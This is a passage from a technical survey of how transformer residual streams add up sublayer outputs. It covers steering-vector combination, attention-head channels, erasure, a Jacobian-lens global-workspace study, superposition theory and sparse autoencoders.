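| Three personality traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

The gain from adding vectors shrinks from 1.95 points with one tone to 0.27 with three. ORBIT, which uses rotation, does better, but its gain also shrinks, from 2.31 to 0.57. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because ORBIT edits the input to every sublayer, while the vectors are added at only a few layers. ORBIT also has an advantage with a single attribute, where there is nothing to combine, and its most effective version adds a small vector after the rotation.

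Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried several ways of combining vectors for writing styles, such as rhyme, slang or rhetorical questions. Scores for style and coherence run from 0 to 100, and they counted text below 75 as somewhat incoherent. The table compares the average score for two styles at once with the score that each style's vector achieved alone:

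| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: change in style | Coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: change in style | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

With four styles, most methods produced either no trace of the requested styles or their opposites. This is partly because the average of four perpendicular unit vectors pushes only a quarter as far along each direction as one vector alone. The smaller push may also explain why text steered this way became more coherent as styles were added.

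Removing the overlap gave results close to those for vectors added at different layers, which suggests that overlap is not the main problem. The test is partial, because Subbiah and colleagues could remove the overlap only when both vectors worked best at the same layer. Otherwise they added each vector at its own layer, as in the second row. Still, even perpendicular vectors are normalised together and pass through the same non-linear sublayers, so there is good reason to expect some loss without any overlap.

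Adding a single vector can leave sentiment nearly unchanged. Du and colleagues took vectors for tone, removed their component along the shared sentiment direction, and added them to Llama at layer 20 during generation. The stream has 4,096 coordinates, so their setting makes the added vector about 0.78 times as long as the stream's own vector. A judge preferred the steered text for its match to the target tone in 93 per cent of comparisons with unsteered text and other controls, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested positive or negative outcome. This is striking for such a large addition, but the task is easier than combining two steering vectors because the prompt stated the outcome and the model could attend to it at every step.

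### Similar features with different effects

An added vector has an effect only if later sublayers respond to it. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) compares learned directions, called features, that seem to mean the same thing. Two of them responded to the word "green" and made "green" more likely as the next word. Suppressing one changed the model's answer for the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature fed later features that deal with colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's hex code for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

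Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. Given examples of text that activates each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the later features that each one feeds, and to 0.355 when the words that each one directly makes more likely were added. Information about where a feature's signal goes therefore helps, but predicting the feature's effect is still difficult even for a capable model.

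### Why the sum guarantees so little

Steering often works, but John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the additive architecture does not explain why, because later sublayers respond non-linearly to an added vector.

A single neuron is enough to see this. Suppose that it computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a is a quantity already in the stream and b is the amount that someone adds along another direction:

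| a | Output with b = 0 | Output with b = 1 | Effect of adding b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same addition does nothing in one context and switches the neuron on in another. This also shows why steering vectors combine badly. If a and b are both steering vectors, adding either one alone has no effect on this neuron, but adding both does. One could not predict this joint effect by measuring the two effects separately, even if the directions were exactly perpendicular.

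Each sublayer's first step, reading the stream with a matrix, is linear, but Hewitt argues that this does not make the whole sublayer linear, since an MLP can compute very complicated functions of what it reads. He grants that additive interventions often work, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that carry an addition forward. If so, whether steering works depends on what a particular model has learned, and researchers should judge it by its results rather than by the architecture.

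### A theorem about linear interfaces

By contrast, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture does force features into fixed subspaces, because parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps. These maps include the unembedding and the product of a head's value and output matrices, which determines what the head copies from one token to another.

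Let h(c) be the stream's vector in a context c, and let W be one of these maps. The theorem concerns a feature f that takes the same value in more than one context and that a fixed list of weights φ can recover from the output of W:

φ · W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here g assigns a number to each value of the feature, such as 1 for positive and −1 for negative. By the theorem, there is then a subspace, the same for all contexts, that contains everything in h(c) relevant to f.

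The proof takes a few lines. Define w = Wᵀφ, so that φ · W h(c) is the same number as w · h(c). If the feature has the same value in two contexts c₁ and c₂, then w · h(c₁) = w · h(c₂), and therefore

w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0.

The two vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the component along w carries the feature's value. The vector w depends on the feature and the matrix but not on the context.

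The argument is valid, but it assumes most of its conclusion. The definition already requires that one fixed weighted sum recover the feature in every context, and w is that weighted sum. The proof doesn't show that a feature such as sentiment has to meet this requirement.

The theorem also restricts where the feature lies less than the word "subspace" suggests. Suppose w is (1, 0), positive texts have vectors such as (1, 5) and (1, −3), and a negative text has (−1, 2). The readout is always right, but the differences between positive and negative texts point in different directions, much as Du and colleagues found in real models. The averages of two classes always lie on a line, so Saurez and colleagues argue that the subspace for a feature with two values must be a single line. However, individual texts can lie far from that line.

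The theorem establishes a fixed reading direction only at one interface. A different head has a different W, so the same construction gives a different w, if a suitable φ exists at all. This agrees with practice, since Tigges and colleagues had to fit a separate sentiment direction in each layer, and the directions from the middle layers worked best on real reviews.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP in place of the final linear map. Its task was division modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number from 0 to 96 that leaves a remainder of a when multiplied by b and divided by 97. (Modulo 7, for example, 3 ÷ 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3.) The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new problems. A linear probe trained on the residual stream vectors that the MLP received reached only about 20 per cent, though guessing would give about 1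 per cent. In some runs with other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too.

The experiment supports the weaker half of their claim, that a transformer doesn't have to make its answer linearly readable when a non-linear component reads it. A model with an ordinary linear output can't be accurate unless its final vector is linearly readable, because the output is itself a linear readout. But half of the sublayers in a normal transformer are MLPs, and each can decode its input much as the MLP in this experiment did. A feature that only the MLPs use could therefore stay in the stream without any single direction from which a linear probe could read it.

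## How attention heads and layers share one vector

The experiments on grammar and sentiment started with a property of the text and searched the stream for its direction. Researchers can also start with a model's weights, which determine the directions each sublayer can read from and write to. From the weights, they can learn how much the sublayers have to share directions, and sometimes what one sublayer passes to another.

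### Reading and writing through narrow matrices

In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 coordinates, but each attention head works with vectors of only 64 numbers. Its value matrix W_V turns a token's 768 numbers into 64, and its output matrix W_O turns 64 numbers back into 768. If a head gives all its attention to one token with vector x, it adds

W_O W_V x

to the stream of the attending token. The product W_O W_V has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank is at most 64. Whatever x is, the head's output is a combination of the 64 columns of W_O, and any part of x that is perpendicular to all 64 rows of W_V has no effect on it. The query and key matrices are just as narrow, so each can respond to at most 64 directions when the head computes its attention weights.

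A later head can use what an earlier one wrote if its reading directions overlap with the earlier head's writing directions. Elhage and colleagues multiply the later sublayer's input matrix by the earlier one's output matrix and call the product "virtual weights", because it acts like a direct connection between the two. The strength of the signal depends on the dot product of the reading and writing directions. The signal changes where the later head attends if it enters through the query or key, and what the head copies if it enters through the value.

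The heads cannot all have subspaces of their own. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head writes in a 64-dimensional subspace. The 12 heads of one layer could divide the stream among themselves, since 12 × 64 = 768, but the 144 heads across all 12 layers would need 144 × 64 = 9,216 perpendicular directions, 12 times as many as there are. The feed-forward sublayers also need directions, since each of their 36,864 neurons reads along one and writes along another. If the heads' subspaces had random orientations, a head would read on average 64/768, or a twelfth, of the squared length of anything another head wrote.

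Trained heads may overlap slightly less than random ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the heads in one layer of a language model and finds weak signs that they read from distinct subspaces and write to somewhat less distinct ones. Word embeddings also leave room for the sublayers. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embeddings mostly use a small fraction of the available directions.

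### Channels between particular heads

A head can write in 64 directions, but a later head may respond to only one or two of them. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such narrow channels in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and earlier research had identified the heads that produce it. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 detects that "John" has occurred before. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this signal to reduce a layer 9 mover head's attention to "John". The mover head then copies "Mary" to the output.

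Merullo and colleagues first measured the connection between two heads with an existing composition score:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the matrix that acts first, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. Pairs of heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore used the singular value decomposition to write each head's matrix as a sum of 64 components:

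W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each component reads along one direction, writes along another, and has a strength sᵢ. Scoring the components separately made the connections stand out. One component of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the head's average for its connection to the mover head. Two components connected the duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads.

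The score for whole matrices can hide such a channel, as a rough calculation shows. If two heads each have 64 equally strong components pointing in random directions among 768 coordinates, their score is about 0.036. If one component of the first head then writes exactly where one component of the second reads, the score for the whole matrices rises only to 0.039, while the score for that component alone rises from 0.036 to 0.125.

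*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) extends this account to the attention weights. A head passes information from a source token to another token when their vectors match a strong pair of singular directions in the head's query–key matrix and the source token's vector also has a component along a strong reading direction of the head's value–output matrix.

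To test whether the model uses the channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted single components by setting their strength to zero. They measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-connected component of one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, although one of the four heads showed little effect. The drop is substantial given that each deletion removes only one of 64 components from one of 144 heads.

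They then replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the component's writing direction, so that the output contained no information from the sentence. A multiple of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name, and a multiple of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The channel therefore carries a position, "first" or "second", rather than the name itself. Components outside the channel had no such effect. Swapping the channel's contents between two similar prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but changed the answer to the other name in only 35 per cent of cases.

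The same channel helps with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, followed by the same list in a different order with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing one. They varied the strengths of three inhibition components together, which gives a three-dimensional space. Different regions of this space made the mover head attend to different objects in the list. When the list had about 9 or 10 objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

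Setting the three components to the region for the right object raised accuracy on lists of three from 64 to 86 per cent. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51 per cent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the region, so this is not a method for building a better model. But it shows that the mover head can respond to finer distinctions than the inhibition heads normally supply, and that a channel of three directions can reach its capacity even though the stream has 768 coordinates.

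Merullo and colleagues found no comparably narrow channel between heads that mark the previous token and the later heads that use this mark to continue repeated sequences. Their score for queries and keys does not apply directly to models with rotary position embeddings, because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices.

### Removing an earlier head's output

A sublayer can remove an earlier sublayer's output from the stream only by adding the negative of that output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some sublayers do this. They found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and heads that mostly attend to the current token and write back a negative version of part of what they read.

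Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, examined a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and 512 coordinates. They measured how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a with the ratio

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it is left. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer. The eight attention heads of the third layer then reduced it to 0.12. Six of them wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head's output, and together these six removed a median of 91 per cent of that output.

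To test whether the cancellation was a coincidence, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the values that the six heads read, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, which shows that the six heads cancel the early output because they read it.

Erasure lets sublayers use the same direction at different depths. Suppose an early head writes 3 along u, and a later head reads this and writes −2.7 along u. If another sublayer then stores a new feature along u, the old signal causes an error of 0.3 instead of 3. Erasure also reduces the old signal's contribution to the vector's length, which normalisation uses to rescale the whole vector. Similarly, a late sublayer in Llama 2 7B cancels the massive activations that arise earlier in the model.

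Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, GELU-4L, and did not test whether the model reuses the cleared directions. That head's output is also unusual. They measured its effect on the next word with direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it favours. By this measure, the head favours "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The result is the same when the head receives unrelated text, which suggests that much of what the later heads erase is nearly constant and carries little information about the text.

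The example also shows how erasure can mislead researchers. Direct logit attribution relies on a head's output surviving to the end of the model. Here, later heads cancelled on average about 61 per cent of the early head's apparent contribution to the choice between the two most likely words. Someone who looked only at the early head would conclude that it helps to predict "bottom".

### Four contributions to a BERT vector

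A vector's total can also be divided by the type of sublayer that wrote each part. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, split BERT's vector e for a token into four terms:

e = i + h + f + c

The term i comes from the input embedding, h from all the attention sublayers and f from all the feed-forward sublayers. The term c combines learned constants called biases with the means that layer normalisation subtracts. BERT normalises the stream after each addition, so every term is also rescaled by all later normalisations.

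Mickus and colleagues measured the share of a term t in a vector e as e · t / ‖e‖². Their four terms sum to e, so the shares always add up to 1. For example, if e = (4, 0) is the sum of two terms, (3, 1) and (1, −1), their shares are 12/16 and 4/16.

On almost 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings, the input term dominated at first but fell to 0.045 in the last layer. Attention's average share never exceeded 0.3, while the feed-forward share was 0.4 or more in most layers. Biases made up as much as 23 per cent of the final vector. They push all vectors towards the same region, which probably contributes to the high cosines between unrelated words. The figures are somewhat biased towards the feed-forward term because its outputs pass through fewer normalisations than those of attention.

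A term's share says little about what it is useful for. Mickus and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on different combinations of terms, one set to predict words that BERT had to guess and another to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Terms used | Word prediction | Word sense |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.1 | 58.1 |
| Attention | 49.3 | 66.7 |
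| Feed-forward | 53.8 | 64.6 |
| Biases | 9.7 | 57.3 |
| All except feed-forward | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| All four | 55.7 | 66.0 |

Always choosing the most frequent sense gives 57 per cent accuracy, so the input and the biases hardly help with word senses. The feed-forward term is the most useful for predicting words, but adding it slightly lowers accuracy on word senses. The complete sum is still within a point of the best result on both tasks, so the classifiers (a linear one for words and a two-layer network for senses) can still use the attention term's information after the other terms are added.

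BERT's own output matrix depends more on the combination of terms. It predicted 1.4 per cent of the words from the feed-forward term alone, 48.8 per cent from that term plus the biases, and 57.3 per cent from all four terms. The feed-forward term seems to include an offset that the biases correct, and a newly trained classifier can learn to make that correction itself.

The split is exact, but the terms are not independent. A feed-forward sublayer computes its output from a stream that already contains attention's output, so the word information in f may have come from other tokens through h. Mickus and colleagues could not trace that information back with a linear map, which left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance in the feed-forward outputs unexplained.

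### Directions that many sublayers use

The inhibition channel connects a few particular heads. Anthropic's 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for directions that a large part of the model can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. The study tests whether models have something that functions similarly and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

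Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change to the stream at layer ℓ does to the stream in the final layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, so it gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate on every coordinate of the final vector. The researchers computed it for many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts and averaged the results:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

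Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at position t in layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same or a later position t′. To read a vector h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result and applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one vocabulary item. The older logit lens skips J_ℓ and works less well in early layers.

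Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, a change along the "spider" direction may make the answer "8" more likely, but in most other texts it will not. If the same change makes the word "spider" more likely in many contexts, that effect remains in the average. The lens therefore finds concepts that the model is generally likely to put into words, even if it doesn't do so in the current text.

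The vocabulary has more items than the stream has coordinates, so the lens vectors together can span the whole stream, but only a limited number are in use at once. The researchers approximated stream vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sums of a few lens vectors with non-negative weights. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically active, and they explained less than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions could. The researchers call the set of such sparse sums the J-space.

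*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examines 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and finds that the stream's geometry is ordered relative to the direction of the predicted token. The region nearest to the prediction stays narrow however wide the stream is, but the models also need the much larger remainder to generate text.

The small J-space component has a large effect on answers. When Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its lens vector for "spider" was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these replacements produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of cases.

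The researchers also built vectors for intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging the residual stream over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped the rest. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

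Three measurements indicate that many parts of the model use these vectors:

- One lens vector can serve different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 16 questions of this type about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges gave the intended answer, or 101 at double strength.
- In the middle layers, feed-forward sublayers produce an output up to about 10 times as large for a lens vector as for a random direction. For the directions along which single neurons write, the output is about as large as for a random one.
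- A small group of attention heads copies lens vectors from one token to another. Disabling the top 1 per cent of middle-layer heads of this type left 67 per cent of the 25 highest-ranked lens words in place at the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent after disabling random heads. It changed the predicted next word at only 5 per cent of positions.

The second measurement is partly a consequence of the method, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the output, and directions that later sublayers respond to strongly are more likely to have such an effect. The researchers also measured the feed-forward response to each vector alone, while a real sublayer receives it together with everything else in the stream. The results for different questions are harder to attribute to how the lens selects directions, because the average contains no information about which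 question the model will have to answer.

### What ablating the workspace spares

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the stream's components along the 10 most active lens vectors at every token, across a range of middle layers. They spared vectors for words the model was about to predict, so that the ablation would not just delete the answer. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammaticality and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation. Its performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The ablation affected mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate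 results from the text.

The residual stream can hold the same information in two forms. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, researchers swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model also correctly continued a sentence with an adjective when no lens vector for "adjective" was active, though one became active when the prompt asked for the part of speech. Features outside the J-space largely handle syntax and similar bookkeeping.

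The study reports several limits of the lens. It has vectors only for single vocabulary items, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. It lists active concepts without showing how they relate to one another, and some of its lists make no sense to readers. It finds little in the first third of the layers, and the researchers do not know whether the cause is the model or the lens. They also cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space or explain how a concept enters it.

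## Storing more features than there are coordinates

Reading every feature exactly, whatever values the others take, requires at least as many coordinates as features. Real models seem to store far more features than this limit allows. According to Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Anthropic researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought they were probably still "orders of magnitude short" of the full set. Even a large model's stream has only tens of thousands of coordinates. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores features along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and its sublayers still work when the readings are slightly wrong.

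### Small overlaps and rare features

Nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find in a large space. Two random directions among d coordinates have a typical overlap of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096. Suppose that k other features are active, each with size 1. Each adds an error of about 0.016 to a reading, but the errors have random signs and partly cancel. Their squares add up to about k/d, so the typical total error is

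√(k/d)

For 50 active features this is 0.11, small compared with a true value of 1.

In the formula, the error depends on how many features are active, not on how many are stored. A model could store a million features in 4,096 coordinates and still read each with an error of 0.11 if only about 50 were active at a time. If all million were active, the error would be 15.6 and the readings would be useless. Superposition therefore works only for features that are absent from most tokens, such as a mention of a particular bridge.

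A non-linear function can remove most of the small errors. For example, an MLP neuron that computes ReLU(reading − 0.5) outputs zero for an absent feature unless the error exceeds 0.5, which is 4.5 times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens about three times in a million, so a model with a million stored features would wrongly detect about three of them alongside the 50 real ones. A feature that is present gives an output of about 0.5, which the next matrix can double to restore the original size. The ReLU removes errors only from readings that should be zero, so this doubling also doubles the error on the present feature. An attention head's value matrix has no such filter and copies the errors along with the signal.

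### The toy-model experiment

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so it is hard to check whether they are in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data with known features. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m coordinates and tries to recover it:

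h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network both writes and reads feature i along column i of W. The diagonal entries of WᵀW therefore determine how strongly each feature appears in the output, and the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps that cause interference. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, multiplied by an importance weight that the researchers chose.

The networks had 20 features to store in 5 coordinates, and each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. The network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. The network with the ReLU did the same when all features were active all the time. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, and the most important features kept their own directions the longest.

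The simplest case has two equally important features and one coordinate. The network can store feature A and drop B, or it can store both by writing A along +1 and B along −1. If it stores both, and A is 0.8 and B is absent, the coordinate is 0.8. The readings are then ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 for A and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for B, which are both correct. If B is also active with size 0.5, the coordinate falls to 0.3, and the readings are 0.3 for A and 0 for B instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

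If p is the probability that a feature is active, the average squared error of the opposite pair is p²/3, while dropping B and always guessing its mean gives p/3 − p²/4. When both features are always active, dropping B is better, with an error of 0.08 instead of 0.33. When each is active 5 per cent of the time, the opposite pair's error is about a twentieth of the error from dropping B. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between solutions like these as the features' sparsity or importance changes.

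With 400 equally important features and 30 coordinates, the features arranged themselves in small groups with regular shapes:

| Arrangement | Features | Coordinates used | Coordinates per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |

Groups lie in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own group. The triangle has the same arrangement as the three loudspeaker settings at 120 degrees, whose readings were useless when all three were on. If only one setting is on at a time, the readings for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets those to zero, so all three readings are exact.

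Rare features can share coordinates more easily, but a feature that is too rare may not be worth storing. When the researchers made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the others moved closer to it. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped storing that feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

As superposition formed, these networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks in which small changes to many inputs at once can exploit the overlaps to shift one reading. The researchers expect superposition to occur in real models but are much less sure about the geometric shapes, which they suspect are partly peculiar to the toy model.

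### Limits on storing and computing

The estimate √(k/d) describes a typical combination of active features. For an unlucky combination, all the overlaps may have the same sign. With 50 features and overlaps of 0.016, the error would then be 0.78 instead of 0.11. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many coordinates are enough to keep the error below a fixed limit for every combination of k active features out of m stored ones:

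- With linear readouts, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and no arrangement can do much better.
- With any method of recovery, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

Ignoring constant factors, storing a million features with 50 active at once takes about 34,500 coordinates if the features are read out linearly, and about 500 if any recovery method is allowed. Storing a billion features raises the linear figure by only half, whereas doubling the number of active features quadruples it. A model therefore has far more room for additional rare features than for additional features that are active at the same time.

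The second formula relies on searching for the combination of features that adds up to the vector and has the smallest total size, and a sublayer can't do this search in one step. Garg and colleagues also showed that giving each readout a bias and an activation function does not greatly increase the number of features. A ReLU can remove typical errors, but it helps little with the worst combinations of features. Real text produces only a tiny fraction of all possible combinations, so a model may do well with fewer coordinates than the guarantee requires.

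The proof also shows that two features can have almost the same writing direction and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a model writes one feature along (1, 0, 10) and another along (0, 1, 10). Their cosine is 0.99, yet readers along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) recover both exactly. Each reader has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions, but the writing directions need not be perpendicular to one another. This arrangement needs longer vectors and is impossible if all readers and writing directions must have length 1.

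Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, but only approximately.

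Adler and Shavit proved a limit on how many new features a layer can compute in tasks such as taking many pairwise ANDs, each of which detects whether two given features are both present. A layer with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features, whereas n coordinates can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n. Specifying which pairs to combine for m′ outputs takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights, each holding a fixed number of bits, so m′ log m′ can't grow faster than n². Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit when only a few inputs are active.

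For 10,000 neurons, the formula gives roughly ten million features, again ignoring constant factors. The limit applies to arbitrary lists of pairs, and a real model's features may follow patterns that take fewer bits to specify. Still, the limit suggests that the sublayer weights restrict the number of useful features to well below the number of nearly perpendicular directions in the stream.

### Undoing the sum with a sparse autoencoder

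Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in superposition without naming them in advance. For a stream vector x, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz

Each of the many features has a reading direction, which is a row of E, and a writing direction, which is a column of D. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. One feature found by this method in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

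The autoencoder's reconstruction is not exact, and later sublayers also receive the part it misses. If the autoencoder explains 90 per cent of the variance, the typical error is still about 0.32 (√0.1) times as large as the variation in the vectors. The missing part could well be important even if it is small. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the J-space explained little of the variance, yet exchanging one of its components often changed the model's answer.

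The features on the list are also not entirely reliable. Barez and colleagues describe features that never activate, duplicates, and lists that change with the random seed. Another problem is splitting, where a general feature in a small autoencoder breaks up into several specific ones in a larger autoencoder. There is also absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which then fails to activate where it should.

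In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a fixed set of features, which they call atoms, could exist despite these problems. They assume that every vector is a sum of a few atoms and that the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways. They prove that describing every vector exactly with a shorter list of features requires at least twice as many features on some inputs. An autoencoder that is too small to list all the atoms should find the most common ones, and larger autoencoders should find these again.

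To test this, they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match in every larger one. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, but random directions in these spaces would have a cosine of about 0.02. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

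They also followed a feature for the initial letter "a". The table gives the share of examples with each two-letter beginning on which the general "a" feature was active:

| Features in the autoencoder | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle autoencoder has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions include some of the general "a" direction. It can therefore represent an "ab" example with one feature instead of two, and the "a" feature stays at zero. The largest autoencoder has enough features for both the general "a" and the specific combinations, and it allows more features to be active. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller autoencoders the same number of active features, the dip disappeared.

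This is good evidence that some splitting and absorption comes from restrictions on the autoencoder and not from the model it describes. It is weaker evidence for atoms in the residual stream, which Peng and colleagues have not tested. Only about 11,000 of 131,072 features matched at a correlation of 0.7 between the largest autoencoders for the two models, so if a universal list of atoms exists, most of it has not been found.

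When researchers already know which feature they want, a simple probe often works as well as a sparse autoencoder. In the part-of-speech experiments on Llama 3 8B, a linear probe on the stream was slightly more accurate than a probe on sparse autoencoder features. This is unsurprising, because a probe on the stream learns from labels for the property and can also use information the autoencoder leaves out. The main advantage of an autoencoder is that it can suggest features nobody thought to label.

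Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to understand models fully to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

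A model may still be able to use the sum in its residual stream even if a complete account of the model is impossible. Researchers would have to identify every feature to give such an account, but a sublayer needs only the few features that its weights respond to.

### Why correlated features are harder

An active feature disturbs the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own, even an absent one, but a ReLU can remove small errors on absent features. Errors on features that are present remain, so it also matters how often overlapping features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much features i and j interact in the summed vector. They call this the "effective interference" and write it as a product of three numbers:

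Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ · πᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

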